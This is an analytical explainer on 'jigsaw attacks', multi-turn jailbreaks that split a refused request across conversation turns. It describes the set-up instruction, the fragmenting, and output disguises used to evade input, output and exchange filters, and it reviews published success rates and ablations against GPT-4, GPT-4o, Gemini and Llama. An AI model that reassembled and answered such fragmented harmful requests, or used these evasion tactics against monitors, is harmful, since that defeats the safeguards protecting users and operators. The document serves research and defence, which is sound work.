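# Jigsaw attacks: harmful requests split across the turns of a conversation

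## What a jigsaw attack is

A jigsaw attack gets a chatbot to answer a question that it would normally refuse. The attacker splits the question across several messages, so that no single message states it, and then asks the chatbot to join the pieces and answer. The name comes from *Jigsaw Puzzles*, by Yang, Qu and colleagues (2024), who tried the method on five large language models of that year and got harmful answers to most of their test questions.

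A jailbreak is any prompting that gets a model past its safeguards. A jigsaw attack is a multi-turn jailbreak, where a turn is one user message and the model's reply. It takes place within one session, a continuous conversation whose earlier turns the model can read. Better-known multi-turn attacks use gradual escalation, starting with acceptable requests and moving step by step towards a forbidden one. A jigsaw attack instead uses fragments, pieces that don't request anything until the model puts them together.

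### What the model reads, and what guards it

The software around a chat model usually sends it the whole conversation at every turn. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a systematization of the research on multi-turn jailbreaks, write this as rₜ ∼ V( · | qₜ, Hₜ₋₁). The reply r at turn t depends on the new message q and the history H of the conversation before it. The new message and its reply then join the history for the next turn. The history begins with any standing instructions from the operator, known as the system prompt. Because the model receives this history, a user can write "make it shorter" without saying what "it" is, and a jigsaw attack relies on the same feature.

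Refusal training is one of several safeguards against harmful questions, and it is built into the model itself. Developers train the model on harmful questions paired with refusals until it declines similar questions on its own. This safeguard stays with the model when someone downloads it, which matters because, as Yang and colleagues point out, models that anyone can download often run with no other protection.

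The other safeguards are separate programs. An input filter reads what the user sends, and an output filter reads what the model writes. In *Exploiting Programmatic Behavior of LLMs*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2023) found that OpenAI used both kinds, along with a model trained to give useless replies to malicious prompts. A filter can be as crude as a list of words, or it can be a guard model, a classifier that labels messages or replies as safe or unsafe. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) described an early public example, a seven-billion-parameter model that sorts both prompts and responses into risk categories.

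A guard model can only judge the text that the operator passes to it. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues, 2024) tested a toolkit called NeMo Guardrails, which by default judged each prompt with no conversation history but could be configured to read the entire conversation. The same product can therefore make a per-turn judgment, based on one message or reply, or a session-level judgment, based on the whole conversation so far, depending on its settings.

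Anthropic has also used an exchange classifier, which evaluates the model's output together with the input that led to it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one that first assesses the prompt, then checks the reply a batch of tokens at a time as the model writes it.

### The four stages

Suppose a restaurant's website has a chat assistant that can read the kitchen handbook. The owner has told it never to reveal the recipe for the house sauce, the developer has trained it to refuse recipe questions, and an input filter and an output filter are both set to block discussion of the sauce. If a customer asks outright what goes into the sauce, the assistant politely refuses.

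A jigsaw attack has four stages. First, the attacker tells the assistant that a question will arrive in pieces, and that it should wait for a signal before joining the pieces and answering. Second, the attacker sends the fragments one per message, and the assistant acknowledges each. The first two fragments might be a couple of ordinary words each, and the next two might be the halves of the word "sauce". Third, the attacker sends the signal, which can be a single word. Fourth, the assistant replies to the signal, and if the attack has worked, the reply contains the recipe that the fragments asked for.

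The safety checks see quite different things along the way:

| Stage | Input filter reading only the new message | Output filter reading only the new reply | The model itself, or a check that reads the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up instruction | An odd request about pieces to come, with no mention of sauce | An acknowledgement | The same request, next to the owner's rule |
| Fragments | A few stray words or letters | More acknowledgements | A question that grows, complete after the last piece |
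| Signal to begin | One harmless word | Nothing yet | The complete question and the order to answer it |
| Answer | Nothing new | Ingredients and quantities | The question and the recipe together |

The input filter never sees the whole request in one message. The set-up instruction is unusual enough that a filter could learn to flag it, but people also paste long texts in parts for innocent reasons, and blocking every such message would annoy them.

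The model is in a better position than the filter to recognise the harmful question, since its history contains every fragment. Yang and colleagues noticed that models sometimes refused right after the last fragment, before the attacker had told them to begin, so they had evidently already connected the pieces. Refusal training can therefore work on a question that nobody has written out in full, though it often fails, for reasons that are harder to explain. Yang and colleagues think that existing defences depend on explicitly harmful wording, so in their set-up they also instruct the model not to write out the joined question, which would put that wording into the history.

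Splitting a request hides the question but not the answer, so an output filter that reads only the answer should be able to recognise a harmful recipe written in plain words. To get past output checks, the set-up instruction used by Yang and colleagues dictates how the answer opens. The red-teamers (testers who play the attacker) in the work of Cunningham and colleagues went further and had the model disguise its replies, for instance by swapping sensitive names for innocent ones. In the restaurant example, the assistant might call every ingredient by the name of a flower. An output filter would then read only the flower names, while an exchange classifier may also read the message that set up the code.

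However, disguising a request can make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on hard science questions under two attacks that fragment the request and obscure the output. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. An attacker who gets past the filters this way may therefore get incorrect instructions.

### Kinds of fragment, and who joins them

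Fragments come in roughly three sizes: phrases, single words and parts of words. Larger pieces are easier for the model to reassemble but more likely to reveal the request. A filter that lists the word "sauce" will catch a message consisting of that word, but not one containing only half of it. In Yang and colleagues' failed attempts, a sensitive word left whole was likewise enough to trigger the model's defences.

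Smaller pieces are harder for the target model to reassemble. When Yang and colleagues split questions at every word, the number of turns grew, and models sometimes answered only part of the question or failed to join the pieces. GPT-4o-mini, the smallest model they tested, often failed because it reassembled the fragments wrongly and answered a different question. A jigsaw attack can therefore fail because the model lost track of the pieces, even if its safeguards didn't work.

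This dependence arises because the target model joins the pieces in a jigsaw attack. In sub-question decomposition, the attacker instead replaces the forbidden question with several complete, answerable ones and combines the answers himself. He might ask the restaurant's assistant which vegetables the kitchen buys, whether any dish contains anchovies, and how long the stove stays on in the afternoon. Each answer gives him a piece of the recipe. The assistant never needs to work out what he is after, and he can put the questions to different assistants on different days.

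A jigsaw attacker can do none of that. A fragment such as "sau" has no useful answer on its own, so the attacker has to get everything in one reply, from a model that has all the fragments in its history. This helps the defender somewhat, because the evidence is all in one place and the model must in some sense have understood the forbidden question in order to answer it. But the attacker can cut a sentence into pieces without knowing anything about the subject, whereas someone who breaks a recipe into useful sub-questions has to know a little about cooking.

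### Where the idea came from

Splitting is an old trick in computer security, where an attacker breaks malicious code into smaller parts, none of which sets off the defences alone. Kang and colleagues applied it to language models in February 2023, under the name payload splitting. They reasoned that a model that follows instructions well behaves rather like a computer program, in that it can store a piece of text under a name, join two pieces, and carry out steps in order. They put all the pieces and the instruction to join them into one prompt. The split version got past OpenAI's safeguards in 92% of the test scenarios where those safeguards stopped the plain request. OpenAI patched its defences against many of the specific prompts, but Kang and colleagues report that modified versions still worked.

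They also suggest that a filter that inspects prompts without running the model has a built-in limit, because in general nobody can predict what a sufficiently complex program will do without running it. This seems right for elaborate encodings. It is less convincing for a plain jigsaw attack, because any filter that has all of the few fragments can easily join them in the order they arrived.

The idea went by other names too. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023), a report on a prompt-hacking competition, lists "token smuggling" and "Fragmentation Concatenation Attack", the latter from 2022. Li, Wang and colleagues automated the single-prompt version in *DrAttack* (February 2024). Their system split a request into phrases by grammatical role and used a harmless example to show the target model how to reassemble them. They also found that two families of open models, Llama 2 and Vicuna,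 were much less likely to begin with the words of a refusal when the request came in fragments.

Attacks that spread one request over several turns came later in 2024. Gibbs and colleagues took prompts written in a simple word-substitution code and divided each over several messages. About a month later, in October, Yang and colleagues published a version that split the request without encoding it. The models in these papers are all old now, so the reported success rates are of historical interest.

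"Payload splitting" is now used loosely. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (2025) applies it to any multi-turn jailbreak that distributes harm over several prompts. *Agentic AI Security* (2025) includes cases without a conversation, such as a job applicant who scatters parts of a hidden instruction through a CV so that a screening program combines them when it summarises the document. "Jigsaw attack" is narrower than either use. It means splitting one refused request into fragments and sending them in separate turns of one session, where the target model joins the fragments and answers the request.

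### How much a defender can observe

In their systematization, Li and colleagues distinguish three levels of safety monitoring by how much the monitor can see. A turn-level monitor inspects only the current message, the reply, or their immediate context. A session-level monitor inspects the full history of one conversation. A cross-session monitor can link several conversations, or several branches of one attack, and analyse them together.

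In the sauce example, a turn-level monitor receives only "sau" and has nothing to act on. A session-level monitor receives the set-up instruction, every fragment and the signal. The customer who spreads his sub-questions over different days could escape that monitor as well, and only someone who linked his visits would notice that he was collecting a recipe. A jigsaw attack can't normally be spread over separate sessions, because the target model needs the fragments in its own history. An assistant that keeps memory between sessions might loosen this constraint.

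An exchange classifier is a turn-level monitor if the operator gives it only the latest message and reply. In a jigsaw attack, that message is a one-word instruction to begin. Cunningham and colleagues instead describe an exchange classifier that evaluates each part of the reply in the context of the full conversation.

Li and colleagues also distinguish the monitor from the judge. The monitor is part of a deployed product and must determine from the conversation whether anything is wrong. The judge is part of the experiment. It is given the question the attacker wanted answered and scores whether the model answered it. The same program can fill either role. For example, Llama Guard was designed as a safeguard, and Yang and colleagues used a later version of it as their judge.

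### Two ways to count success

Models don't give the same reply every time, so experimenters usually repeat an attack and can measure its success in two ways. Success per attempt is the share of all attempts that produce a harmful answer. Success per question is the share of questions for which at least one attempt succeeds. Yang and colleagues made five attempts at each of 189 questions, so success per attempt is out of 945 and success per question is out of 189.

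Success per attempt and success per question can differ widely. Suppose an attacker has ten questions about the restaurant's secrets and tries each five times, and 20 of the 50 attempts succeed, so success per attempt is 40%. If those 20 successes all fall on four questions, success per question is also 40%. If two attempts succeed on each question, it is 100%.

Success per question matters more to a patient attacker, who can try again, but it rises with the number of attempts. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance, five attempts succeed at least once about 67% of the time, and fifteen attempts about 96% of the time. Yang and colleagues allowed five attempts per question in their main experiment and fifteen when they compared their attack with others, so the percentages from the two parts aren't directly comparable. The 93.76% average over five models in their abstract is success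 per question with five attempts.

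## The first experiment: 189 questions sent in pieces

Yang and colleagues at Monash University wanted to know how often a model will answer a harmful question split into pieces if it refuses the same question asked whole. They started from a public set of 500 questions in ten categories. Because each reply from a commercial model costs money, they dropped the categories of legal, medical and financial advice, then removed by hand questions that seemed unrealistic or too similar to others. That left 189 questions about illegal activities, hate speech, malware, physical harm, fraud, pornography and privacy violations.

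The researchers tested five models: Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo (GPT-4 from here on), GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They put each question to each model in three ways. In the baseline, they asked it directly. In the next version, they sent the set-up instruction and then the question in pieces, with each sensitive word whole in its own message. In the full version, they also split up the sensitive words.

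The experiment consisted of three runs with five attempts at each question, which comes to 2,835 attempts per model for each way of asking. Llama Guard 3 judged the replies. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the three runs, with the rate per attempt before the slash and the rate per question after it. The bottom row is a plain average of the five models.

| Model | Asked directly | Split around sensitive words | Sensitive words split too |
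|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.04 / 0.18 | 44.51 / 71.60 | 52.70 / 84.83 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12.59 / 27.16 | 79.93 / 98.40 | 86.88 / 99.12 |
| GPT-4 | 0.85 / 1.59 | 93.63 / 98.59 | 93.65 / 99.65 |
| GPT-4o | 3.60 / 5.29 | 54.74 / 80.60 | 66.81 / 89.42 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.95 / 5.29 | 84.66 / 97.88 | 86.63 / 95.77 |
| Average | 4.21 / 7.90 | 71.49 / 89.41 | 77.33 / 93.76 |

Gemini's 0.04% is one harmful answer in 2,835 direct attempts, so its later 52.70% is a large increase. Llama's result is less striking than it looks, because Llama answered about a quarter of the questions at least once when asked directly. Yang and colleagues suspect that Llama had no separate filters.

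Most of the increase over direct asking came with the first kind of splitting, which left sensitive words whole. Cutting those words added 12 points to the per-attempt rate for GPT-4o and 8 for Gemini, but practically nothing for GPT-4. However, the first kind of splitting also introduced a set-up instruction, so the table can't separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of the fragments. Yang and colleagues ran further comparisons to do that.

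### What the 93.76% counts

The headline success rate of 93.76% is per question, meaning that on the average model about 177 of the 189 questions got a harmful answer at least once in five attempts. A single attempt worked about 77% of the time. Reading 93.76% as the chance that one jigsaw attack succeeds overstates that chance by 16 points on average and by 41 points for Gemini.

The success rate per question cannot be calculated from the success rate per attempt alone. On Gemini, 52.70% of attempts succeeded. If every attempt had that same chance of success, whatever the question and the results of earlier attempts, all five attempts at a question would fail with probability (1 − 0.527)⁵, or about 0.024. At least one attempt would then succeed on about 97.6% of questions, but the measured figure is 84.83%. All five attempts failed on about 29 of the 189 questions, compared with the four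 or five expected under that assumption.

So the chance of success varied between questions, with some failing repeatedly and others getting through most of the time. On the questions that Gemini answered at least once, about 62% of attempts succeeded. GPT-4o shows the same pattern. If every question had the same odds, fewer than one should have failed on every attempt, but about 20 did.

Subject matter explains some of this. Gemini was unusually good at refusing malware questions, which most of the other models answered readily. GPT-4 answered the fraud questions on every attempt.

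Clustering means an attacker gains less by retrying. The questions still unanswered after five attempts are mostly the difficult ones, so a sixth attempt at one of them probably has a much lower chance of success than 52.70%.

### When the model can't put the pieces together

GPT-4o-mini's results differ from those of the other models in the table. When Yang and colleagues split the sensitive words into pieces, the attack's success rate against GPT-4o-mini rose by two points per attempt but fell by two points per question, from about 185 questions to 181. This can happen if the finer pieces help slightly on most questions but make every attempt fail on a few.

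The likely cause is that GPT-4o-mini tends to reassemble fragments wrongly. The restaurant's assistant might receive "sau" and "ce", join them incorrectly, and explain how the kitchen makes its sausages. The customer would have got past the owner's rule without getting the sauce recipe. A model that misreads a particular pair of fragments may well do so on all five attempts, which would explain why the loss appears per question. GPT-4o-mini also did slightly better when the researchers let it write out the joined question first, which fits this explanation. But the difference is only four questions and the table has no margins of error, so some of it may be luck.

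A jigsaw attack therefore needs a target that can remember fragments over several turns, rebuild the question and follow the instruction to wait. Developers are trying to improve all of these abilities for ordinary users, so it would be unwise to rely on models failing to rebuild the question. A model with these abilities may still refuse to answer. Yang and colleagues regard GPT-4o-mini as less capable than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but it gave harmful answers more often, presumably because the other two models' safeguards were better at catching the rebuilt question.

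### How reliable the judge was

People didn't read most of the replies, so the results depend on Llama Guard 3. To check it, Yang and colleagues took 500 replies at random and scored each for harmfulness from 1 to 5. GPT-4 scored the same replies, and a reply counted as harmful if both scores were 3 or more. The researchers then compared these labels with Llama Guard's using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

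κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of replies on which the two sets of labels agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given the share of replies labeled harmful in each set. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.747 overall. It was 0.830 for GPT-4o, 0.801 for Gemini, 0.717 for Llama, 0.627 for GPT-4 and 0.551 for GPT-4o-mini.

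GPT-4o-mini's kappa of 0.551 probably makes the agreement look worse than it was. When most replies are harmful, two judges will often agree by chance, so a few disagreements are enough to lower kappa. If each set of labels had 87% of the model's replies as harmful, a kappa of 0.551 would mean the two sets agreed on about 90% of replies. Gemini's kappa of 0.801, with 53% of replies harmful, also works out to about 90% agreement.

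The direction of the errors is more worrying. GPT-4o-mini sometimes answered only some of the fragments, and Yang and colleagues think this produced relatively more false positives, where Llama Guard counted a failed attack as a success. Success per question is very sensitive to such mistakes, because one false positive in five attempts is enough to count the question as a success. A judge that mistook a random 5% of failed replies for successes would credit the attack with about 23% of the questions on which all five attempts had failed.

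Llama Guard evidently had little trouble with plain refusals, since Gemini scored near zero on direct questions. It has more trouble with muddled replies, and finer splitting produces more of them. The human scorers had also invented the attack, though they could label a reply harmful only if GPT-4 agreed.

The choice of questions matters too. Whether a question is "unrealistic" is a matter of opinion, and another team would have kept a different set. The questions also aren't all equally forbidden. Yang and colleagues' example for the pornography category concerns a business that is legal in many countries.

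The paper's comparison with other attacks gives some idea of how much these choices matter. It used 50 questions from AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, and GPT-4 scored the replies, with only the top score counting as a success. Against GPT-4, the jigsaw attack's success rate per question was 92% with fifteen attempts allowed, compared with 99.65% with only five attempts in the main experiment. It still did better than two single-turn attacks, one based on persuasion (88%) and one in which a second model keeps rewriting the prompt (54%).

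Yang and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version at the Conference on Language Modeling in 2025. They report the same headline result, 93.76% on 189 questions and five models, and add that the attack performed consistently on jailbreaking benchmarks.

### Later tests on newer models

No one appears to have published a rerun of the 189 questions on models from 2025 or 2026, or a test of the original attack on a leading 2026 model.

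Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) came closest in *SEMA*. They trained a language model to write multi-turn attacks and used the jigsaw attack as a baseline, running it on 520 AdvBench questions and 159 from HarmBench, another standard set. They made one attempt per question, so the results are comparable with the success rate per attempt in the original experiment, not with the 93.76%.

| Target model | AdvBench, % | HarmBench, % |
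|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.9 | 17.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.7 | 32.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.7 | 62.3 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 0.8 | 13.2 |

Of these, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-oss-20B date from 2025. All the figures are below the original experiment's 77% average, but that doesn't mean models had become safer. The two smallest targets are themselves from 2024, and Feng and colleagues changed the attack. To save money, they used GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-4 Turbo to do the splitting. They also cut off replies at 300 tokens for the two smallest models and 500 for GPT-4.1-mini, although the original set-up instruction asks for a long answer. The judges were different too, and the one that marked the AdvBench replies was the strictest Feng and colleagues used. Researchers also rarely tune a rival's method as carefully as their own.

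The first three rows fit the idea that the attack needs a capable target. Its success rate rises steeply from Qwen, which has three billion parameters, to GPT-4.1-mini. Feng and colleagues found an even steeper rise on AdvBench, from 1.7% to 31.4%, for FlipAttack, which reverses the request so that the model has to turn it back round. The success rate fell from 68.1% to 6.7% for an attack that adds computer-generated text to the request and so gives the model nothing to reassemble. Small models may be failing to decode the scrambled requests, and Feng and colleagues warn that target models may not fully understand them.

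The result for GPT-oss-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, is harder to explain. The model should be able to join a few fragments, but it rarely gave a harmful answer. Feng and colleagues limited it to 1,000 tokens in all, which might have left some answers unfinished. The limit can't be the whole explanation, because a gradual-escalation attack called Crescendo succeeded on 21.2% of the AdvBench questions against the same model with the same judge. The model may have recognised the joined question while reasoning about it, or its developers may have trained it on similar attacks, but the results don't show which.

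The measured success rate here depended heavily on the judge. On the HarmBench questions, 25.8% of GPT-oss-20B's replies contained no stock refusal phrases. One classifier counted 13.2% as successful attacks, and another counted none.

Feng and colleagues also tested whether attacks that had worked on one model would work on another. Of the split AdvBench questions that had succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B, 58.6% succeeded against GPT-4.1-mini, almost exactly the rate for all the questions, so success against the smaller model didn't predict success against the larger one. If this is typical, different questions tend to succeed against different models, and an attacker can't find out which questions will work on a large model by testing them on a small one.

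A lower success rate in a later test doesn't show that the original measurement was wrong. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had AI agents rebuild 30 published attacks from their papers, matching each paper's questions, target model and judge as far as possible. The new success rates differed from the published ones by 5.7 points on average, some higher and some lower. The match looks a little closer than it should, because the agents got another try whenever a result fell more than ten points short. But published rates seem to be roughly reproducible when the conditions stay the same.

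They are less useful when the conditions change. MLCommons, an industry consortium, warns in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) that an attack's published success rate may not reflect how well the attack works in the benchmark's own tests. The 58.7% for GPT-4.1-mini likewise comes from one modified version of the jigsaw attack, tested with short replies and a strict judge. A carefully tuned version might well do better.

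## Controlled comparisons: instructions, splitting or turns

A jigsaw attack combines a set-up instruction, a split question and delivery over several turns, and any of these could produce the harmful answer. To find out which does, Yang and colleagues compared their full attack with reduced versions of it.

### The instruction without the splitting

To measure what splitting adds, the researchers kept the set-up instruction but sent the whole question in the second message. In the restaurant example, the customer would tell the assistant to expect a question in pieces, then ask for the sauce recipe all at once. The table gives success per attempt in percent. The last column is the difference, in percentage points, between a whole question and a fully split one.

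| Model | Asked directly | Instruction, question whole | Instruction, question fully split | Added by splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.04 | 37.81 | 52.70 | +14.89 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12.59 | 27.73 | 86.88 | +59.15 |
| GPT-4 | 0.85 | 91.64 | 93.65 | +2.01 |
| GPT-4o | 3.60 | 6.56 | 66.81 | +60.25 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.95 | 61.62 | 86.63 | +25.01 |

Splitting the question hardly mattered on GPT-4. The instruction raised the success rate from under 1% to nearly 92% when the harmful question was written in plain words in a single message. Any filter that read that message received the whole question, so hiding the question from filters can't be why the attack works on GPT-4.

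GPT-4o showed almost the reverse pattern, as the instruction added three points and the splitting added sixty. The attack on Llama also needed the splitting, although the instruction roughly doubled its success rate. For Gemini and GPT-4o-mini, the instruction accounted for about 70% of the total increase over direct asking. Averaged over the five models, the instruction added 41 points and the splitting 32, but these averages don't represent any of the individual models.

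On at least some models, splitting matters even less to an attacker who can try several times. Given five attempts per question, GPT-4o-mini answered 91.01% of the whole questions at least once and 95.77% of the split ones. But GPT-4o answered 18.17% of the whole questions and 89.42% of the split ones.

Yang and colleagues reworded each question into a standard form before splitting it, but left the direct questions in their original wording. They say the attack doesn't depend on this step, but some of the gap between direct and split questions could come from the wording. They also couldn't test splitting without an instruction, because an assistant that receives a fragment such as "sau" with no explanation will ask what the user means.

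Splitting the question into smaller pieces did not always make the attack more successful. When the researchers sent every word separately, the success rate on Gemini was 28.22%, almost ten points lower than when they sent the question whole. On GPT-4o it was 41.94%, far above the rate for a whole question but below the 54.74% from isolating only the sensitive words. On Llama it reached 83.63%. The added turns made it easier to lose pieces of the question, and on Gemini this lowered the success rate more than the extra disguise raised it.

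Changing where a sensitive word was cut made little difference. In one version, Yang and colleagues cut words using each model's own tokenizer, the software that divides text into the units a model reads. Success was within two points of the original method on four models and 3.4 points lower on Gemini. But tokenizers leave many common words whole, and the researchers used their original cuts for those, so the two versions may have been much the same. The result therefore may not show that the attack works without breaking words into unfamiliar units.

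### One message or several turns

Next they kept the fragments and varied the delivery. One version put the set-up instruction and all the fragments into a single message. Another was also a single input, but laid out as a finished conversation, with the acknowledgements that models typically give between fragments and the signal to begin at the end. The third was the ordinary attack with real turns. These are the success rates per attempt, in percent:

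| Model | Real turns | Written-out dialogue | All fragments in one message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 52.70 | 44.52 | 35.06 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 86.88 | 86.88 | 87.87 |
| GPT-4 | 93.65 | 91.96 | 90.48 |
| GPT-4o | 66.81 | 17.57 | 10.86 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.63 | 89.10 | 38.48 |

Using multiple turns made almost no difference for Llama and GPT-4. The attack on Llama required splitting the question, but how the pieces were delivered didn't matter, so the single-prompt payload splitting of 2023 would presumably have worked just as well.

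Yang and colleagues think the single-message version does worse because the fragments trigger the model's safeguards when they appear together. That explanation fits GPT-4o but not GPT-4o-mini, where the attack's success rate more than doubled with the written-out dialogue, even though that version also puts every fragment into one input. The dialogue adds the acknowledgements and the closing signal, which may have made GPT-4o-mini less likely to refuse or helped it keep track of the fragments. The success rate can't distinguish between these possibilities, because a refusal and a muddled answer both count as failures.

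The 49-point gap on GPT-4o between a written-out dialogue and a real one is the hardest result to explain, because the words are nearly the same. With real turns, the model's software marks which words came from the user and which from the model, and any filter on incoming messages receives the fragments one at a time. Either difference could contribute to the gap. But a filter applied to everything OpenAI serves can't be the whole explanation, because the attack worked almost as well on GPT-4 when the fragments arrived together. GPT-4o could also sometimes recognize the question across real turns, since some of its refusals came when the last fragment arrived, before the signal to begin.

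Even with all fragments in one message, GPT-4o gave a harmful answer to 27.51% of the questions at least once in five tries.

### Taking the set-up instruction apart

Besides announcing the pieces, the set-up instruction tells the model not to write out the joined question, to begin its answer in a set way that includes a disclaimer, and to give detailed steps. Yang and colleagues removed some of these parts while keeping the question fully split. The table shows how much the success rate per attempt changed, in percentage points, compared with the complete attack.

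| Part removed | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on writing out the joined question | −23.81 | −3.18 | −0.63 | −34.43 | +1.94 |
| Disclaimer | −35.77 | −24.02 | −20.11 | −0.04 | −10.44 |
| Disclaimer and fixed opening | −45.08 | −34.29 | −43.70 | −2.58 | −17.11 |
| Disclaimer, fixed opening and ban | −50.90 | −42.96 | −72.80 | −16.86 | −28.64 |

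When the models were allowed to write out the joined question, the attack lost 34 points on GPT-4o but less than one on GPT-4. Yang and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 and Llama tended not to write it out even when allowed to, because the instruction still required them to begin with the disclaimer. Lifting the ban therefore changed little in what GPT-4 wrote. Once the disclaimer and fixed opening were gone, lifting the ban reduced the attack's success on GPT-4 by another 29 points, which suggests that the written-out question did trigger refusals when GPT-4 was likely to produce it.

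The disclaimer has the opposite pattern. Removing it made no difference on GPT-4o but lowered the attack's success rate by 10 to 36 points on the other models. Yang and colleagues included it to get past checks on the output, but the experiment doesn't show that it works this way. It may work because a model that has begun an answer as instructed is more likely to continue it. The success rate on Llama fell by 24 points without the disclaimer, even though the researchers doubted that Llama had separate filters.

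The paper doesn't discuss an odd result in GPT-4o's column. Removing only the ban lowered the success rate to about 32%, but removing the ban, the disclaimer and the fixed opening together left it at about 50%, so the shorter instruction worked better than the longer one. This is a guess, but a disclaimer may make a harmful question look more suspicious when the full question appears next to it.

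### Different causes in different models

The version with the most parts removed comes closest to testing splitting alone. It still asks the model to join the fragments and answer in detailed steps, but it drops the ban, the disclaimer and the fixed opening. GPT-4 gave a harmful answer on about 21% of attempts with this version, compared with about 92% when it got the full instruction and a whole question. GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern, with 50% and under 7%. The attack evidently succeeds on the two models for different reasons. GPT-4 follows the instruction about how to answer almost regardless of how the question is presented, while GPT-4o usually refuses a question that is presented whole.

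As with GPT-4o, the attack on Llama depended on splitting the question, but as with GPT-4, it didn't depend on spreading the fragments across turns. The attack on Gemini depended on every component. Leaving the question whole lowered its success rate by 15 points, putting the fragments in one message by 18, lifting the ban by 24 and dropping the disclaimer by 36. These losses add up to 92 points, although the complete attack succeeded on only 53% of attempts. They overlap because each component works partly through the others, so it makes no sense to ask what share of Gemini's harmful answers came from splitting.

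Developers can't assume that a fix for one model will work on another. Training GPT-4 to recognise split questions would have helped little if it still answered whole questions after the same instruction, and training GPT-4o to distrust disclaimers would have had no measurable effect.

These results come from one team using one family of instructions on five models from 2024. They come without margins of error, so gaps of a point or two, such as GPT-4's gain from splitting, may be due to chance, but chance can't explain the large differences between models.

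### A coded request in one message or several

Gibbs and colleagues had already isolated the effect of turns in a different attack. They replaced the revealing words in a request with harmless ones and gave the model a key. In the restaurant example, the key might say that "umbrella" means "sauce", and the customer would ask how the kitchen makes its umbrella. One version put the key, the coded request and the decoding instructions in a single message. The other sent the key one entry at a time, then the coded request at the end. Because the two versions had nearly identical text, a difference in success should come from the turns.

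Gibbs and colleagues tested 382 encoded prompts, spread over eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, both in one message and over several turns, and labelled the replies by hand. On average, 21.0% succeeded in one message and 24.1% over several turns. Yang and colleagues found a much larger gain: real turns beat a single message by 25 points on average, mostly because of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The encoding may explain the difference, since it disguises the request in both of Gibbs and colleagues' versions and leaves less for the turns to hide. They dropped unencoded requests after early trials in which almost none succeeded, so their data don't measure how turns affect requests in plain words.

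They put more weight on a second measure, the share of successful prompts that worked in only one of the two forms. For Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful prompts worked only over several turns and 8.3% worked only in one message. For GPT-3.5, a third worked only in one message and none worked only over several turns. A developer who tested Opus with single messages alone would have missed many of the successful prompts.

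However, Gibbs and colleagues ran each prompt only once in each form, and they acknowledge that some of the differences may be random. Suppose many prompts each succeed half the time in either form. If each is run once in each form, about two thirds of those that succeed at all will succeed in only one. A figure like Opus's 50% could therefore arise even if turns had no effect.

The direction of the imbalance is better evidence, but it rests on few prompts. With about 48 prompts per model, Opus's percentages are consistent with 12 successful prompts, five of which worked only over several turns and one only in a single message. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 22% of the time.

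Six of the eight models also understood fewer requests when the key was split across turns, and the share GPT-4 understood fell from 77.1% to 58.6%. Among the requests that models understood, attacks succeeded 28.7% of the time in one message and 36.1% over several turns. Turns may therefore both weaken safeguards and confuse the model, and these effects may partly cancel out in the overall average. GPT-4o-mini's trouble with finely split words is consistent with this explanation.

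Most of that advantage came from prompts that told the model to encode its answer as well. When models understood those prompts, success rose from 38.6% in one message to 54.1% over several turns. For prompts that allowed a plain answer, it rose only from 22.9% to 26.7%. An ordinary jigsaw attack asks for a plain answer, so the smaller gap is probably more relevant.

### Pressing a conversation into one prompt

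*One-Shot is Enough* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether multi-turn attacks need separate turns by combining each conversation into one message. It used 537 conversations in which professional red-teamers had got harmful answers. The study kept only the red-teamers' messages and arranged them in three layouts: a bulleted list, a numbered list and something resembling computer code. The table shows the percentage of replies that an automated judge scored as harmful. The average of the three layouts is calculated from the published rates.

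| Model | Original conversation | Average of the three layouts | Best of the three layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5 | 78.5 | 89.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0 | 61.6 | 70.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1 | 87.7 | 95.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.5 | 86.4 | 95.5 |

The single prompt beats the original conversation on two models and loses on two, on average. Ha and colleagues emphasise the last column, where the single prompt wins on every model, by up to 17.5 points. But that column compares the most harmful of three replies to the single prompt with only one reply to the original conversation, so the average is a fairer comparison.

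The most harmful answers, those with the judge's maximum score, were rarer with single prompts than in the original conversation for ten of the twelve combinations of model and layout. GPT-4o-mini gave such answers in 31.7% of the original conversations and for between 15.6% and 22.9% of the single prompts. Something in the conversation apparently helped to get complete answers, though single prompts could still get moderately harmful ones.

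The code-like layout did best overall. Ha and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other collections of multi-turn attacks, and across the three collections and four models this layout beat the original conversation in 11 of 12 comparisons. However, its prompt also told the model to answer every item fully. Since the wording of an instruction mattered so much on GPT-4, some of the gain may come from this instruction rather than from the layout or the number of turns. The judge also read only the final reply of each original conversation, whereas the reply to a single prompt could answer all the messages, giving the judge more text in which to find something harmful.

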